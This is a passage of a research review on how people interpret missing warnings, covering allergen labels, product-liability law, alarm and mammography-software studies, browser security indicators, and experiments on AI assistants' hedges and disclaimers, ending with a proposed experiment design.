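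A decade earlier, however, Michael Ursic had found in *The Impact of Safety Warnings on Perception and Memory* (1984) that people rated brands as safer and more effective when they came with a safety warning. The nut-allergic shoppers suggest how both results could be true. A warning can make people think both that a type of product is dangerous and that this manufacturer is careful. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether they already knew about the danger. If people already know that insect spray is poisonous, they learn little about the spray from a warning, and they may see a brand without one as careless.

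A missing warning matters less on a familiar product, partly because people stop looking for one. In *Characteristics and purchasing behaviours of food-allergic consumers*, Cochrane, Gowland and colleagues (2013) surveyed 949 people in Britain who had food allergies or bought food for someone who did. When buying a product for the first time, 64% always read the label, but only 34% read it on every purchase. The rest could easily miss a new warning on a familiar packet and wouldn't notice if an old one disappeared.

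People also rely on their own experience instead of the label. Several shoppers in Barnett and colleagues' study ignored a warning because they had eaten the product before without trouble, and one planned to keep buying hers until she had a reaction. Past experience is weak evidence about contamination. Graham and colleagues cite Canadian tests in which most foods with a hazelnut warning had little or no hazelnut, while the rest ranged from 0.4 to 2,167 parts per million. Amounts can also vary within a batch, so eating one chocolate bar without harm doesn't guarantee that the next is safe.

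### What the law lets buyers expect

In the United States, a manufacturer can be liable for an injury if a reasonable warning about a foreseeable risk would have made the product safer. This gives buyers some reason to expect warnings about serious hidden dangers, but not about obvious ones. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of the law, says that sellers generally needn't warn about obvious or commonly known risks, so a kitchen knife may be sharp even if it carries no warning.

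This exception exists partly because unnecessary warnings can weaken necessary ones. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a construction worker who was burned in a propane fire argued that the warnings on the gas cylinders should have covered more. Judge Stephen Williams rejected the idea that adding warnings has almost no downside. He wrote that readers have limited time and attention, and that each extra item "dilutes the punch of every other item".

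Only 34% of Cochrane and colleagues' respondents always avoided products with a relevant "may contain" allergen label, and one shopper in Barnett and colleagues' study compared the labels to the boy who cried wolf. Fear of being sued still encourages manufacturers to add them, because a company is more likely to face a claim for leaving out a warning than for including an unnecessary one. To change that incentive, the World Allergy Organization's panel agreed that companies that comply with the regulations shouldn't be liable for reactions to unintended allergens.

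Courts sometimes require a warning even when the danger is obvious. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1999), a 17-year-old caught his hand in a meat grinder after his employer had removed the safety guard. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that even when people can see the danger, a warning can tell them that there is a safer way to do the job. The teenager might not have known that guards existed. The warning missing from the answer about aspirin and sertraline would likewise have told the user about a safer option, which was to ask a pharmacist.

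## Do people notice, and act on, the silence of a warning system?

Unlike shoppers, who can take their time over a label, people who work with alarms usually have another task to do at the same time, which they can continue while the alarm is silent. Researchers have therefore measured what people do when the alarm is silent as well as when it sounds.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warning systems, distinguished compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means carrying on when it is silent. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out that both words describe behaviour and imply no particular cause, such as trust. People who carry on when an alarm is silent are therefore relying on it, whether they concluded from the silence that all is well or forgot that the alarm exists.

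In theory, compliance and reliance should each depend on a different kind of mistake. False alarms should reduce compliance because they make warnings less believable, while misses should reduce reliance because they make silence less believable.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to control a drifting target while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no help. The other three heard a synthesised voice announce these failures. The voice made no mistakes for one group, gave 32 false alarms but no misses for another, and missed 32 failures but gave no false alarms for the third. The researchers told students in the last two groups which kind of mistake to expect.

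Misses affected only reliance. Students with the miss-prone alarm went along with its silence in 5% of the failures it missed, and they did worse at the joystick task because they kept checking the gauge. When the alarm sounded, they responded as quickly as students with the perfect alarm (0.37 seconds against 0.41).

False alarms affected both compliance and reliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, longer than the 0.91 seconds unaided students took to spot the same failures. They also did worse than the unaided group on the joystick task while the alarm was silent, apparently because they were watching the gauge even though this alarm never missed a failure.

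Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to distrust the whole system. Alternatively, the students may have looked at the gauge early to judge the next alarm faster, not because they doubted the silence. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked people's eyes during simulated drone flights. Frequent false alarms again drew attention towards the raw readings and away from other tasks.

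Results from driving studies are more mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often whatever the false-alarm rate. In one study, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

The students with the miss-prone alarm show that people can refuse to rely on silence. But they had two advantages that an assistant's users rarely have. They knew in advance that the alarm would miss failures, and after every trial the screen showed whether they had answered correctly.

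### Cancers that the software left unmarked

In breast screening, trained readers examine X-rays called mammograms and decide which women to recall for more tests. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas that a reader might overlook. Its designers didn't intend a lack of marks to count as a diagnosis.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 British readers 60 sets of mammograms with the detection software's marks. Half of the sets contained a cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. The readers found so few of these missed cancers that the researchers asked 19 other readers to examine the same mammograms without the software.

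| What the software had done with the cancer | Recall rate with the software | Recall rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas (11 cancers) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cancers) | 21% | 46% |

Some of these cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. When the researchers left out six that experienced readers had judged nearly impossible to detect, the recall rates for unmarked cancers were 33% with the software and 54% without it.

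The readers had good reason to think that an unmarked mammogram was probably healthy. All 20 had used the software in an earlier trial, in which each group of 60 cases included only one or two unmarked cancers and six to eleven unmarked healthy cases. The software also marked most healthy mammograms, so a mark was weak evidence of cancer and the absence of marks was more informative. In the new study, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and the researchers concealed this change from the readers. Only ten readers filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer seemed distracting. They were relying on an out-of-date idea of how often the software caught cancers, like a user whose chat has switched to a new model without their noticing.

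The missing marks may not explain the whole difference. The researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Readers without the software also did better on the cancers it had marked correctly. That difference could be due to chance, but it is about as large as the one for unmarked cancers. The odds of recall without the software were 2.1 times as high for correctly marked cancers and 2.4 times as high for unmarked ones that were probably visible. Readers without the software may have been more willing to recall women in general, since they also recalled slightly more healthy women. Or the software may have hindered readers in some way unrelated to the missing marks.

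*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) used a more realistic sample of about 10,000 mammograms, 315 of them from women with cancer. Readers using the software recalled 82% of the women whose cancer it had marked correctly and 15% of the other women with cancer. This difference doesn't show that missing marks misled anyone, because an obvious cancer is easier for both software and readers to find. The sample also included 230 cancers that doctors had diagnosed only after the original screening, and many of those may have been invisible at the time.

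Gilbert and colleagues argue that missing marks did not mislead the readers, who recalled 29 women without a correct mark. But the readers did not recall the other 164, and without a comparison group the study can't show how many of those women they would have recalled unaided.

These readers examined each mammogram before they saw any marks, which may have protected them. *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use* (Toda, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) used the same order with 12 doctors and 200 chest X-rays. The software missed 13 of the 65 abnormalities, and at least one doctor found 12 of those. Toda and colleagues warn that doctors who see the marks from the start may pay less attention to what the software missed. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* found fewer misses in laboratory experiments on rare cancers when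 people used the marks to confirm a search than when the marks appeared automatically.

Someone who asks an assistant about two medicines usually sees the answer before forming their own view, so they are more like a doctor who sees the marks from the start.

### Silence compared with an explicit all-clear

A system that finds nothing can say so instead of staying silent. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, compared the two approaches in four experiments, each with 36 to 39 people who weren't medical experts. After some training, participants looked at 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The software flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy mammograms.

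In the first experiment, flagged images came with the message "Cancer Present" and the rest had no message. In the third, unflagged images came with "Cancer Absent". The second and fourth used less certain wording. Flagged images in both came with "Cancer Likely", and unflagged images in the fourth came with "Cancer Not Likely".

Participants missed more cancers in the experiments where every image had a message. The gap between unflagged and flagged cancers was also much wider in those experiments (F(1, 148) = 34.31, p < .001). So showing an "absent" or "not likely" message on an image with cancer did more harm than showing no message.

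Of the 190 images that the software didn't flag, ten contained a cancer, so the chance of cancer was about 5% whether the screen showed "Cancer Absent" or nothing. Someone who knew these rates and reasoned perfectly would have treated the two screens alike.

Patterson and Kunar had predicted this difference because they expected people with no recommendation to search more thoroughly. Without a "Cancer Absent" message to give them the answer, participants have to decide for themselves whether an image shows a cancer. Participants were also less willing to report a cancer in an unflagged image when every image had a message. Some may have seen something suspicious and dismissed it because of the message.

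The study offers much weaker evidence that silence alone did harm. No group worked without the software, so we don't know how many cancers people would have missed without it. In the second experiment, participants missed more cancers when the software correctly displayed "Cancer Likely" than when it displayed no message. Reliance on silence would have produced the opposite result, and the researchers couldn't explain the finding.

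If an assistant says "I found no interaction between these" when it finds none, its silence becomes less misleading, just as a "TRUE" tag on some headlines makes the lack of a tag on others less misleading. But when the statement is wrong, users will probably rely on it more heavily than they would on silence, which is the same drawback "Cancer Absent" has.

### Signs that people didn't miss

Participants may have inferred less from silence because of the feature-positive effect, which Newman, Wolff and Hearst demonstrated in adults in 1980. People had to work out what made some displays of symbols "good", and they found the rule more easily when a particular symbol appeared only in the good displays than when it appeared only in the other displays. Users should likewise find it easier to learn that a warning means danger than that a missing warning means safety.

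Internet security provides a practical test of whether people notice a missing signal. Browsers used to show a padlock when a site used HTTPS, which protects the connection, and nothing special when it used HTTP, which lets others on the network read or alter the page. Some banks also asked customers to choose a personal picture and told them not to enter their password if the picture was missing.

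Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, recruited 67 customers of one bank to do some online banking. The researchers removed the HTTPS signs at one login, removed the customer's picture at the next, and finally replaced the password page with a full-page security warning. They could verify most people's behaviour at each step:

| What customers saw | Entered their password |
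|---|---|
| No HTTPS signs | 63 of 63 |
| No personal picture | 58 of 60 |
| Full-page warning | 30 of 57 |

Nobody mentioned the missing HTTPS signs when asked about any difficulties. The explicit warning stopped nearly half of the customers, but it always came after the other changes, which might already have made some of them suspicious. Many participants were playing a role with test accounts, but 23 of 25 using their own accounts still logged in when their picture was missing.

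A notice in place of the missing picture said that the bank was upgrading the feature, so customers who noticed the change had an innocent explanation for it. Lee and Bauer, in *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, used a similar "under maintenance" notice on a simulated banking site with 482 people, and 73% entered their password. Among those who saw the standard version of the picture, 75% did so, although more than nine in ten said they normally looked at it before logging in. Several participants emailed to ask whether they should proceed. Many of the others may also have noticed that the picture was missing and accepted the excuse.

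The missing pictures are therefore better evidence that people don't act on an absence than that they don't notice it. The missing HTTPS signs are stronger evidence about noticing, because no notice replaced them.

People can do better when they are looking for an absence. Lee and Bauer describe a study by Herzberg and Margulies in which about 60% of users detected a fake login page with no security picture. The users were computer science students who knew that attacks might happen and could earn bonus marks for spotting them, and the researchers excluded the 26% who didn't try. The students knew to look for a missing picture, and an assistant's user would likewise have to know which warning to expect.

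### Why browsers changed what silence means

The padlock was a sign of safety, so customers should have become more careful when it disappeared. *Proposal*, a 2014 plan by Chrome's security team to mark HTTP pages as non-secure, cited the bank study as evidence that people generally don't perceive the absence of a warning sign. Yet browsers were guaranteed to give no warning in only one case, when the connection was unprotected HTTP.

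In *Moving towards a more secure web* (2016), Emily Schechter, who worked on Chrome, announced that from January 2017 the browser would label HTTP pages as non-secure if they collected passwords or credit card numbers. The Chromium Blog's *Evolving Chrome's security indicators* (2018) explained that Chrome would soon extend this label to all HTTP pages and gradually remove the positive signs from HTTPS pages, "so that the default unmarked state is secure".

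Browsers now warn users when a connection is unprotected, so failing to notice that there is no warning is mostly harmless. Someone who never thinks about browser security will carry on, which is the right thing to do as far as connection security goes. This works because a browser can tell HTTP from HTTPS. An assistant has no comparable test for whether two medicines are dangerous together, so it can't safely let users treat a missing warning as a sign that the combination is safe.

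Even a reliable browser warning covers only one kind of danger. Search Engine Journal reports that Google found people took the padlock to mean that a site was safe, when it meant only that the connection was secure. A fraudulent shop can also use HTTPS. Removing the padlock removes a misleading sign, but people could still assume that a page with no warning is safe.

### Getting used to warnings

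Bitdefender's *unencrypted website expect to start being shamed by google chrome from january* quotes a second reason Google gave for the change, that users "become blind to warnings that occur too frequently". This is habituation, in which people respond less to something after repeated exposure. It differs from the distrust that false alarms cause, because people can get used to a warning even if it is correct every time.

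Habituation should also make it harder to notice when a warning disappears. A user who has stopped reading the "ask your pharmacist" line at the end of every answer probably won't notice the first answer without it, even if the omission is informative.

There is little direct evidence for this. Lee and Bauer compared a group that logged in twice with a standard group that logged in five times. When the picture was missing at the last login, 68% of the first group and 75% of the standard group entered their password, a difference that could easily be chance. Five logins over a few days is also very little exposure compared with months of using a bank's website or an assistant. In the same study, a blinking picture reduced the share who logged in without it to 57%, but that result was only just significant and was one of eleven comparisons.

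### Carrying on without drawing a conclusion

The mammogram readers seem to have acted on silence, while the bank customers seem to have ignored it. These findings are compatible because both groups carried on with what they were doing. A warning interrupts people and gives them a reason to check. Without one, a busy person may not check, even if they have never wondered what the silence means.

*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes several ways that mammogram readers can miss cancers the software hasn't marked. Readers may learn that unmarked mammograms are usually healthy and search them less. They may start to require stronger signs of cancer before recalling a woman whose mammogram has no mark. Dealing with false marks may also leave them less time to search, which can happen even if they don't rely on the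 software. Some of these errors occurred even though readers reported mistrusting the software, so asking people whether they trust a system won't reveal whether its silence affects them.

An experiment could test whether people take a warning system's silence as evidence of safety or simply aren't prompted to check. It would compare three groups facing the same hazard, one with no warning system, one with a working system that stays silent, and one that knows its system is off. If silence matters only because nothing prompts a check, all three groups should miss the hazard equally often. If people draw a conclusion from silence, the group with the working system should miss it most, because only they can take its silence as evidence of safety. A habit of relying on the system to check would also affect long-time users who knew it was off. The researchers would need to tell the third group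 that their system was off long before the hazard appeared, since the announcement could itself remind them to check.

Another test would be to show readers the software's marks only after they have searched for cancer themselves. If a reader suspects cancer, then sees that the software marked nothing and withdraws the suspicion, the missing mark must have affected their judgement, because they had already finished searching. Alberdi and colleagues found a hint of this in data from the earlier trial. Readers who were unsure about a healthy woman without the software tended to move closer to the correct decision not to recall her when they used the software. The researchers suspect that the missing marks reassured them.

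Eye-tracking could show whether a reader who missed a cancer had looked at it. If they never looked, they may have cut their search short. If they looked for a long time and dismissed it, the lack of a mark may have changed how they interpreted it. Researchers could also vary the hit rate people believe a system has. If people draw conclusions from silence, those conclusions should get stronger as that rate rises, whereas simple forgetfulness shouldn't depend on it.

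The user who took the aspirin noticed that the third answer had no warning and drew a conclusion from that. Another user might have taken the aspirin without noticing any difference between the answers. Learning how often the assistant misses drug interactions could have changed the first user's mind. The second would have needed something to interrupt them, and a standing notice they had seen hundreds of times probably wouldn't have.

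## What have experiments with AI assistants found?

Unlike alarms and mammogram software, AI assistants write sentences, so people may interpret a missing warning from them differently. Since 2024, researchers have shown thousands of people AI-generated answers with and without hedges, labels and notices. Most of these experiments measured the effect of including a caveat. They don't show what people conclude when one is missing, because a warning could make people more careful without its absence making them feel safe.

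### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Suppose a researcher gives one group the answer about aspirin and sertraline with a warning, and another group the same answer without it. If the unwarned group is more willing to take the two together, the warning worked, but this doesn't show that the lack of a warning reassured anyone. The unwarned group saw only one answer and had no particular reason to expect a warning, so they may have kept the beliefs they had before they asked.

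A researcher can also mark the doubtful parts of one answer and measure how readers interpret the unmarked parts, much as the headline experiments did with tagged and untagged stories.

The user who took the aspirin had seen two warnings before they got the answer without one, so they were in neither position. To study that situation, a researcher has to let people get used to an assistant's caveats and then leave one out.

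### How people treat a plain answer

People seem to rely on an answer with no hedge about as much as on one that sounds certain. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave 25 Americans 106 questions about the capitals of countries they were unlikely to know much about. For each question, participants saw only the opening words of an AI agent's answer, then chose whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up later.

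In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants relied on an AI assistant called Marvin nearly 90% of the time when it began its answer with something like "I'm certain it's". When it began with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. They relied on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is" at almost the same rate as the confident ones. Zhou and colleagues concluded that people interpret the lack of any marker of confidence or doubt as a sign of certainty.

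That may be right, but the experiment measured what people did, not how certain they thought Marvin was. Someone could rely on a plain answer because most answers are plain, without forming any view about Marvin's confidence. People also relied on both kinds of answer so often that a difference between them would have been hard to detect.

Each participant saw a mix of confident, hedged and plain openings. By the time they reached a given plain opening, they had probably seen Marvin hedge several times, which gave them a reason to treat a missing hedge as meaningful. This makes the task more like the aspirin case than an experiment in which each person sees one answer would be. But no group saw only plain openings for comparison. If people who had never seen Marvin hedge would also have relied on it 90% of the time, the missing hedges made no difference.

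Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, used a similar task with bilingual speakers, who answered in English and in French, German, Japanese or Mandarin. They report that people rely on plain answers even more than on confident ones. They also found that participants were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than in English, which makes sense because Japanese speakers hedge more. A habitual hedge is weak evidence of doubt, but its absence could be quite strong evidence of confidence, just as a missing warning can be informative when an assistant warns about nearly everything.

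Rathi and colleagues studied models from 2024, and there seems to be no published replication with current assistants. A newer model might not matter much for this task, since participants never saw a complete answer. But users have changed, and someone who has relied on an assistant every day for two years may have learned to expect different things from a plain answer than someone trying one for the first time.

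A complete answer gives people more information to judge by than its tone does. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate factual claims and opinions on a sliding scale, read an AI response, and then rate them again. The responses varied in detail and in whether they sounded unsure, moderately confident or very confident. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident responses also shifted people's ratings but persuaded fewer people to switch sides.

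A moderately confident tone isn't necessarily a plain one, so this result doesn't show how people treat an answer with no hedge. It does suggest that sounding more certain isn't always more persuasive. Wu and colleagues also found that when the AI sounded unsure, people were more likely to move away from its position, and those who did had often misunderstood which side it was on.

### Adding hedges, notices and labels

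The wording of a hedge affects how much people rely on an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers. An impersonal version along the lines of "there is uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people handle AI errors and found that warnings about errors in general had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, medical students were about as likely to take ChatGPT's diagnostic advice whether or not they saw the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes". In another, a warning made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of specific false claims. Descriptions of where a particular system tends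 to fail looked more promising, and in one study they helped people catch errors in three kinds of task.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) is an exception, finding that even a general warning helped. Participants classified 60 pictures of tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common, with suggestions from an AI that kept making the same kind of mistake, and then classified another 25 without the AI. People who had read a warning about AI errors and biases were less likely to carry the AI's mistake over into their own decisions. The warning didn't fully protect them, and in a later experiment, people who had AI help and a warning still made more errors than people who had no AI.

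The warning probably helped Vicente and Matute's participants because they could count the cells themselves. A warning that an AI may be wrong gives people a reason to use their own judgement, but someone asking whether sertraline interacts with aspirin usually can't judge the answer without checking another source.

In one experiment, some participants read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, and others read that it was right 80% of the time. The two statements are equivalent, but people who read about the errors were less inclined to follow wrong suggestions. Those who read only about the successes could have worked out the error rate, but it seems to have affected them less when the message didn't state it.

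More specific information can change people's opinion of an assistant without making them feel better able to use it. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, assigned 500 American adults to five groups. The comparison group saw several health conversations with a chatbot, with only the standing notice "AI can make mistakes" under them. The other four groups went through a series of cards that explained particular risks with examples, then saw the same conversations. Some cards covered the general risks of language models, and others covered the risks of using them for health. Some groups also read about how the models work.

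People who saw the cards trusted AI less for health information, averaging 2.73 on a five-point scale compared with 3.13 in the comparison group. The difference of 0.45 standard deviations (d = −0.45) is large for an experiment of this kind. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones (d = −0.26). Explaining how the models work made no statistically significant difference.

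The cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The cards may have raised some people's confidence and lowered others', since people who did better on a two-question quiz about AI were more confident with the cards than without. But this was one of 15 exploratory tests, so the result needs to be replicated.

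People can be confident about when to rely on an assistant and still be wrong. In the comparison group, people who understood language models less were more trusting and more confident about when to rely on them, so making some of them less sure might have been an improvement. Nobody had to act on an answer, so the experiment can't show whether participants' decisions got better. It also can't show what the standing notice does, because every group had some form of warning.

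In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A comparison group saw no banner. For everyone else, a banner stayed above the chat throughout. The mildest banner said that the chatbot was AI and not human. A stronger one added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The strongest also warned of harm to relationships and well-being.

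The mildest banner had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two stronger ones reduced trust in the chatbot, belief in its objectivity and willingness to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw them were about as likely as the comparison group to think they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or try to repair the conflict.

The contrast between opinion and influence may be less sharp than the title suggests. The stronger labels lowered people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not far below the smaller effects on trust. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the confidence intervals include reductions as large as 0.19 and 0.20. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter, so the study can't rule out a meaningful effect.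 The evidence on repairing the conflict is firmer, since the interval for the strongest label runs from −0.12 to +0.09 and excludes an effect of that size.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing perceived approval. The chatbot treated each user's conduct as justified, and users mostly didn't discount its support, even when a label warned that it might do this regardless of the facts. People also felt just as understood and cared for by the chatbot when they saw the labels, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that its influence may work through those feelings.

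Warren, Eser and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). They showed each of 5,151 American AI users one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer was right for some participants and wrong for others. It came either with no indicator or with one such as a confidence label, a percentage or a list of sources.

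People rated answers with a high-confidence indicator 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.62 for answers with a low-confidence indicator. Right answers scored 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. Both gaps were tiny, but the indicators affected ratings about as much as correctness did, even though they had no connection with whether the answers were right. Once the researchers revealed which answers were correct, the differences between indicators disappeared.

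Ratings often didn't differ between people who saw a confidence label and people who saw none. This is unsurprising, because someone who sees one screenshot without a label doesn't know there could have been one. In the medical version, even the people who saw no label saw a caveat, because every answer ended by telling the user to consult a healthcare professional.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people and surveyed 1,000. In the survey, 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about a health question. Yet asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common ways of checking an answer. People who want to know when a chatbot is unsure but don't ask depend on it to tell them.

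The interviewees disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or as how closely the answer matched its source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked, and concluded, "So I wouldn't need to do that." A missing hedge could plausibly give the same impression, but the interviews covered only visible indicators.

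A caveat can also raise trust. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) describes an exploratory study with 52 respondents, some of whom took a disclaimer about AI as a sign of honesty. If many users react this way, an assistant that drops its disclaimers might seem less trustworthy, but a study this small can't show how common the reaction is.

### The unmarked parts of a marked answer

Villavicencio and colleagues tested what happens when an assistant shows doubt about parts of an answer. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions each, with an answer from a language model that was right half the time. Everyone got the same answers, but the display differed between four groups of 48:

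- The comparison group saw no sign of uncertainty.
- One group saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer.
- Another saw the answer as a diagram of a central claim with arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- The last saw the text with a red background behind individual words, darker where the model had been less sure of its choice of word.

Participants could click on links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

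Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% in the comparison group. Agreement rose by about six percentage points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The diagram didn't change agreement, but it made people check less. They clicked on a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the comparison group, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. No display made people's final answers more accurate.

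An implied truth effect could explain why marking individual words increased agreement. When a few words are red, readers may assume the rest of the answer has been checked. But the model hadn't checked the unshaded words. The shading showed only how readily the model had produced each word, so a false statement could appear unshaded if the model had produced it readily.

Villavicencio and colleagues asked about each answer as a whole, so the experiment doesn't show that this happened. People may have agreed more because the display looked sophisticated, or because seeing the model's uncertainty made it seem honest. The displays also differed in much more than how finely they divided up the uncertainty, since one was a diagram and another was coloured text. One person who saw the diagram said they hadn't checked because the tool seemed to summarise all the key information, but they were reacting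 to what was on the screen, which has little to do with missing marks.

People who saw the diagram checked less than the comparison group but were less confident in their own answers. People can stop checking without feeling reassured. These participants may have thought the question was too hard for a web search to settle, or that the diagram had already shown them where the difficulties were.

Marks on individual words also cannot show some kinds of error, such as contradictions between statements. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to highlight anything doubtful in long AI-written texts. Participants highlighted single words, sentences and whole passages, but also connections between statements that might each have been true. One reader noticed that a text said astronomers first detected something in 1968, although they had supposedly observed it in 1054. If the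 model's confidence in each date was high, both could be left unmarked even though they contradict each other.

Mei and colleagues then built a tool that lists the doubtful points in an answer, explains each one and suggests what to do about it. In a test with 18 people, it helped them check an answer more efficiently than simple confidence marks did. A good list also suggests that the points left off it don't need checking. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted this kind of guidance, and proposed that the chatbot put some parts in bold and ask users to fact-check them.

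No published study of AI assistants seems to have tested whether marking some parts of an answer makes the unmarked parts more believable. The test would be fairly simple. Researchers would show one group an answer with no marks and another group the same answer with marks on some sentences, then ask both groups how likely it is that a particular false sentence, unmarked in both versions, is true. If the second group believed that sentence more, the marks elsewhere would be responsible.

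### When an expected caveat disappears

There seems to be no published experiment in which people get used to an assistant's caveats and then receive an answer without one, although a limited search could have missed one. None of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' review does this.

The closest evidence comes from three games that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues ran after their first task, with 25 new people in each. Marvin, the AI assistant, answered 50 trivia questions and got half of them wrong. After each question, participants found out whether they had been right to rely on it. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking the answer up.

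In one game, an AI assistant called Marvin always sounded certain when it was right and unsure when it was wrong. After about 20 rounds, participants were relying on 99% of its confident answers and about 1% of its hedged ones. These figures probably overstate how well people learn, because the researchers had removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying. Still, the results show that many people can learn how well an assistant's hedges predict its errors if they get immediate feedback.

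In another game, Marvin sounded certain about five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds and made no such mistakes after that. Participants never fully recovered, and made the right choice in only 86% of the later rounds. In the last game, Marvin's early mistakes were to hedge on right answers, and participants made the right choice in 98% of the later rounds. People seem to find it harder to adjust after an assistant is wrongly confident than after it is wrongly cautious.

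The five wrong answers lacked a hedge that Marvin would normally have given, which is a kind of missing caveat. But each had a phrase like "I'm sure" instead of the hedge, so participants were responding to something Marvin said, whereas the aspirin user had only the missing caveat to interpret.

### An experiment that would test it

The experiment would use fictional medicines, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. Participants would ask an assistant about 20 pairs of these medicines, knowing that half of all pairs are dangerous. After reading each answer, they would either take the two medicines or give up one point to read the leaflet first. They would lose five points for taking a dangerous pair. After each round, they would learn whether the pair was dangerous.

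Four groups would see the assistant follow different warning policies:

| Group | Warnings on 10 dangerous pairs | Warnings on 10 safe pairs | Risk after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never warned | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Selective warnings | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Random warnings | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Near-constant warnings | 9 | 9 | 50% |

The assistant would then give everyone the same answer about the same dangerous pair, describing what each medicine is for without any warning. At these prices, reading the leaflet is worthwhile when the risk is above 20%, so only the group with selective warnings would have a good reason to take the last pair without reading it.

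A policy of including a caveat in nearly every answer is realistic, at least for medical advice. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis (2026) put 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a medical professional, so someone who asked those models about their symptoms would rarely have seen an answer without that advice.

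The researchers would record whether people choose to read the leaflet, since asking about safety first might prompt them to check. Before the leaflet opens, participants would rate how safe the pair is and whether the assistant thinks they should go ahead. Competing accounts of what people do with a missing warning predict different results:

| How people respond to the missing warning | Perceived safety of the last pair | Checking |
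|---|---|---|
| They consider how well earlier warnings matched the danger | Highest with selective warnings, equal in the other groups | Lowest with selective warnings |
| They find any break from earlier warnings reassuring | Higher the more warnings they have seen | Lower the more warnings they have seen |
| They check only when a warning prompts them | The same in every group | Equally rare in every group |
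| Earlier warnings have made them wary of everything | Lower the more warnings they have seen | Higher the more warnings they have seen |
| They have stopped reading the warnings | With near-constant warnings, the same as if the warning were there | With near-constant warnings, the same as if the warning were there |

To test the last of these, the researchers would give some people in each group the final answer with its usual warning. They would then ask everyone whether the final answer had contained a warning. People who had stopped reading the warnings would often get this wrong. The question would also help to distinguish them from people who noticed that the warning was missing and suspected that the assistant had malfunctioned. Those people might check the answer more than anyone else.

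Perceived approval needs its own predictions. The last question would mention a plan, such as "I'm going to take both of these tonight. What is each one for?" If people treat the assistant as an adviser, perceived approval should be higher in the groups that think the pair is safer. If they treat it as a gauge, perceived safety could vary between groups while perceived approval stays low in all of them. If perceived approval is equally high in every group, even the one that never saw a warning, that would suggest people infer it mainly from the assistant's willingness to answer, not from the missing warning.

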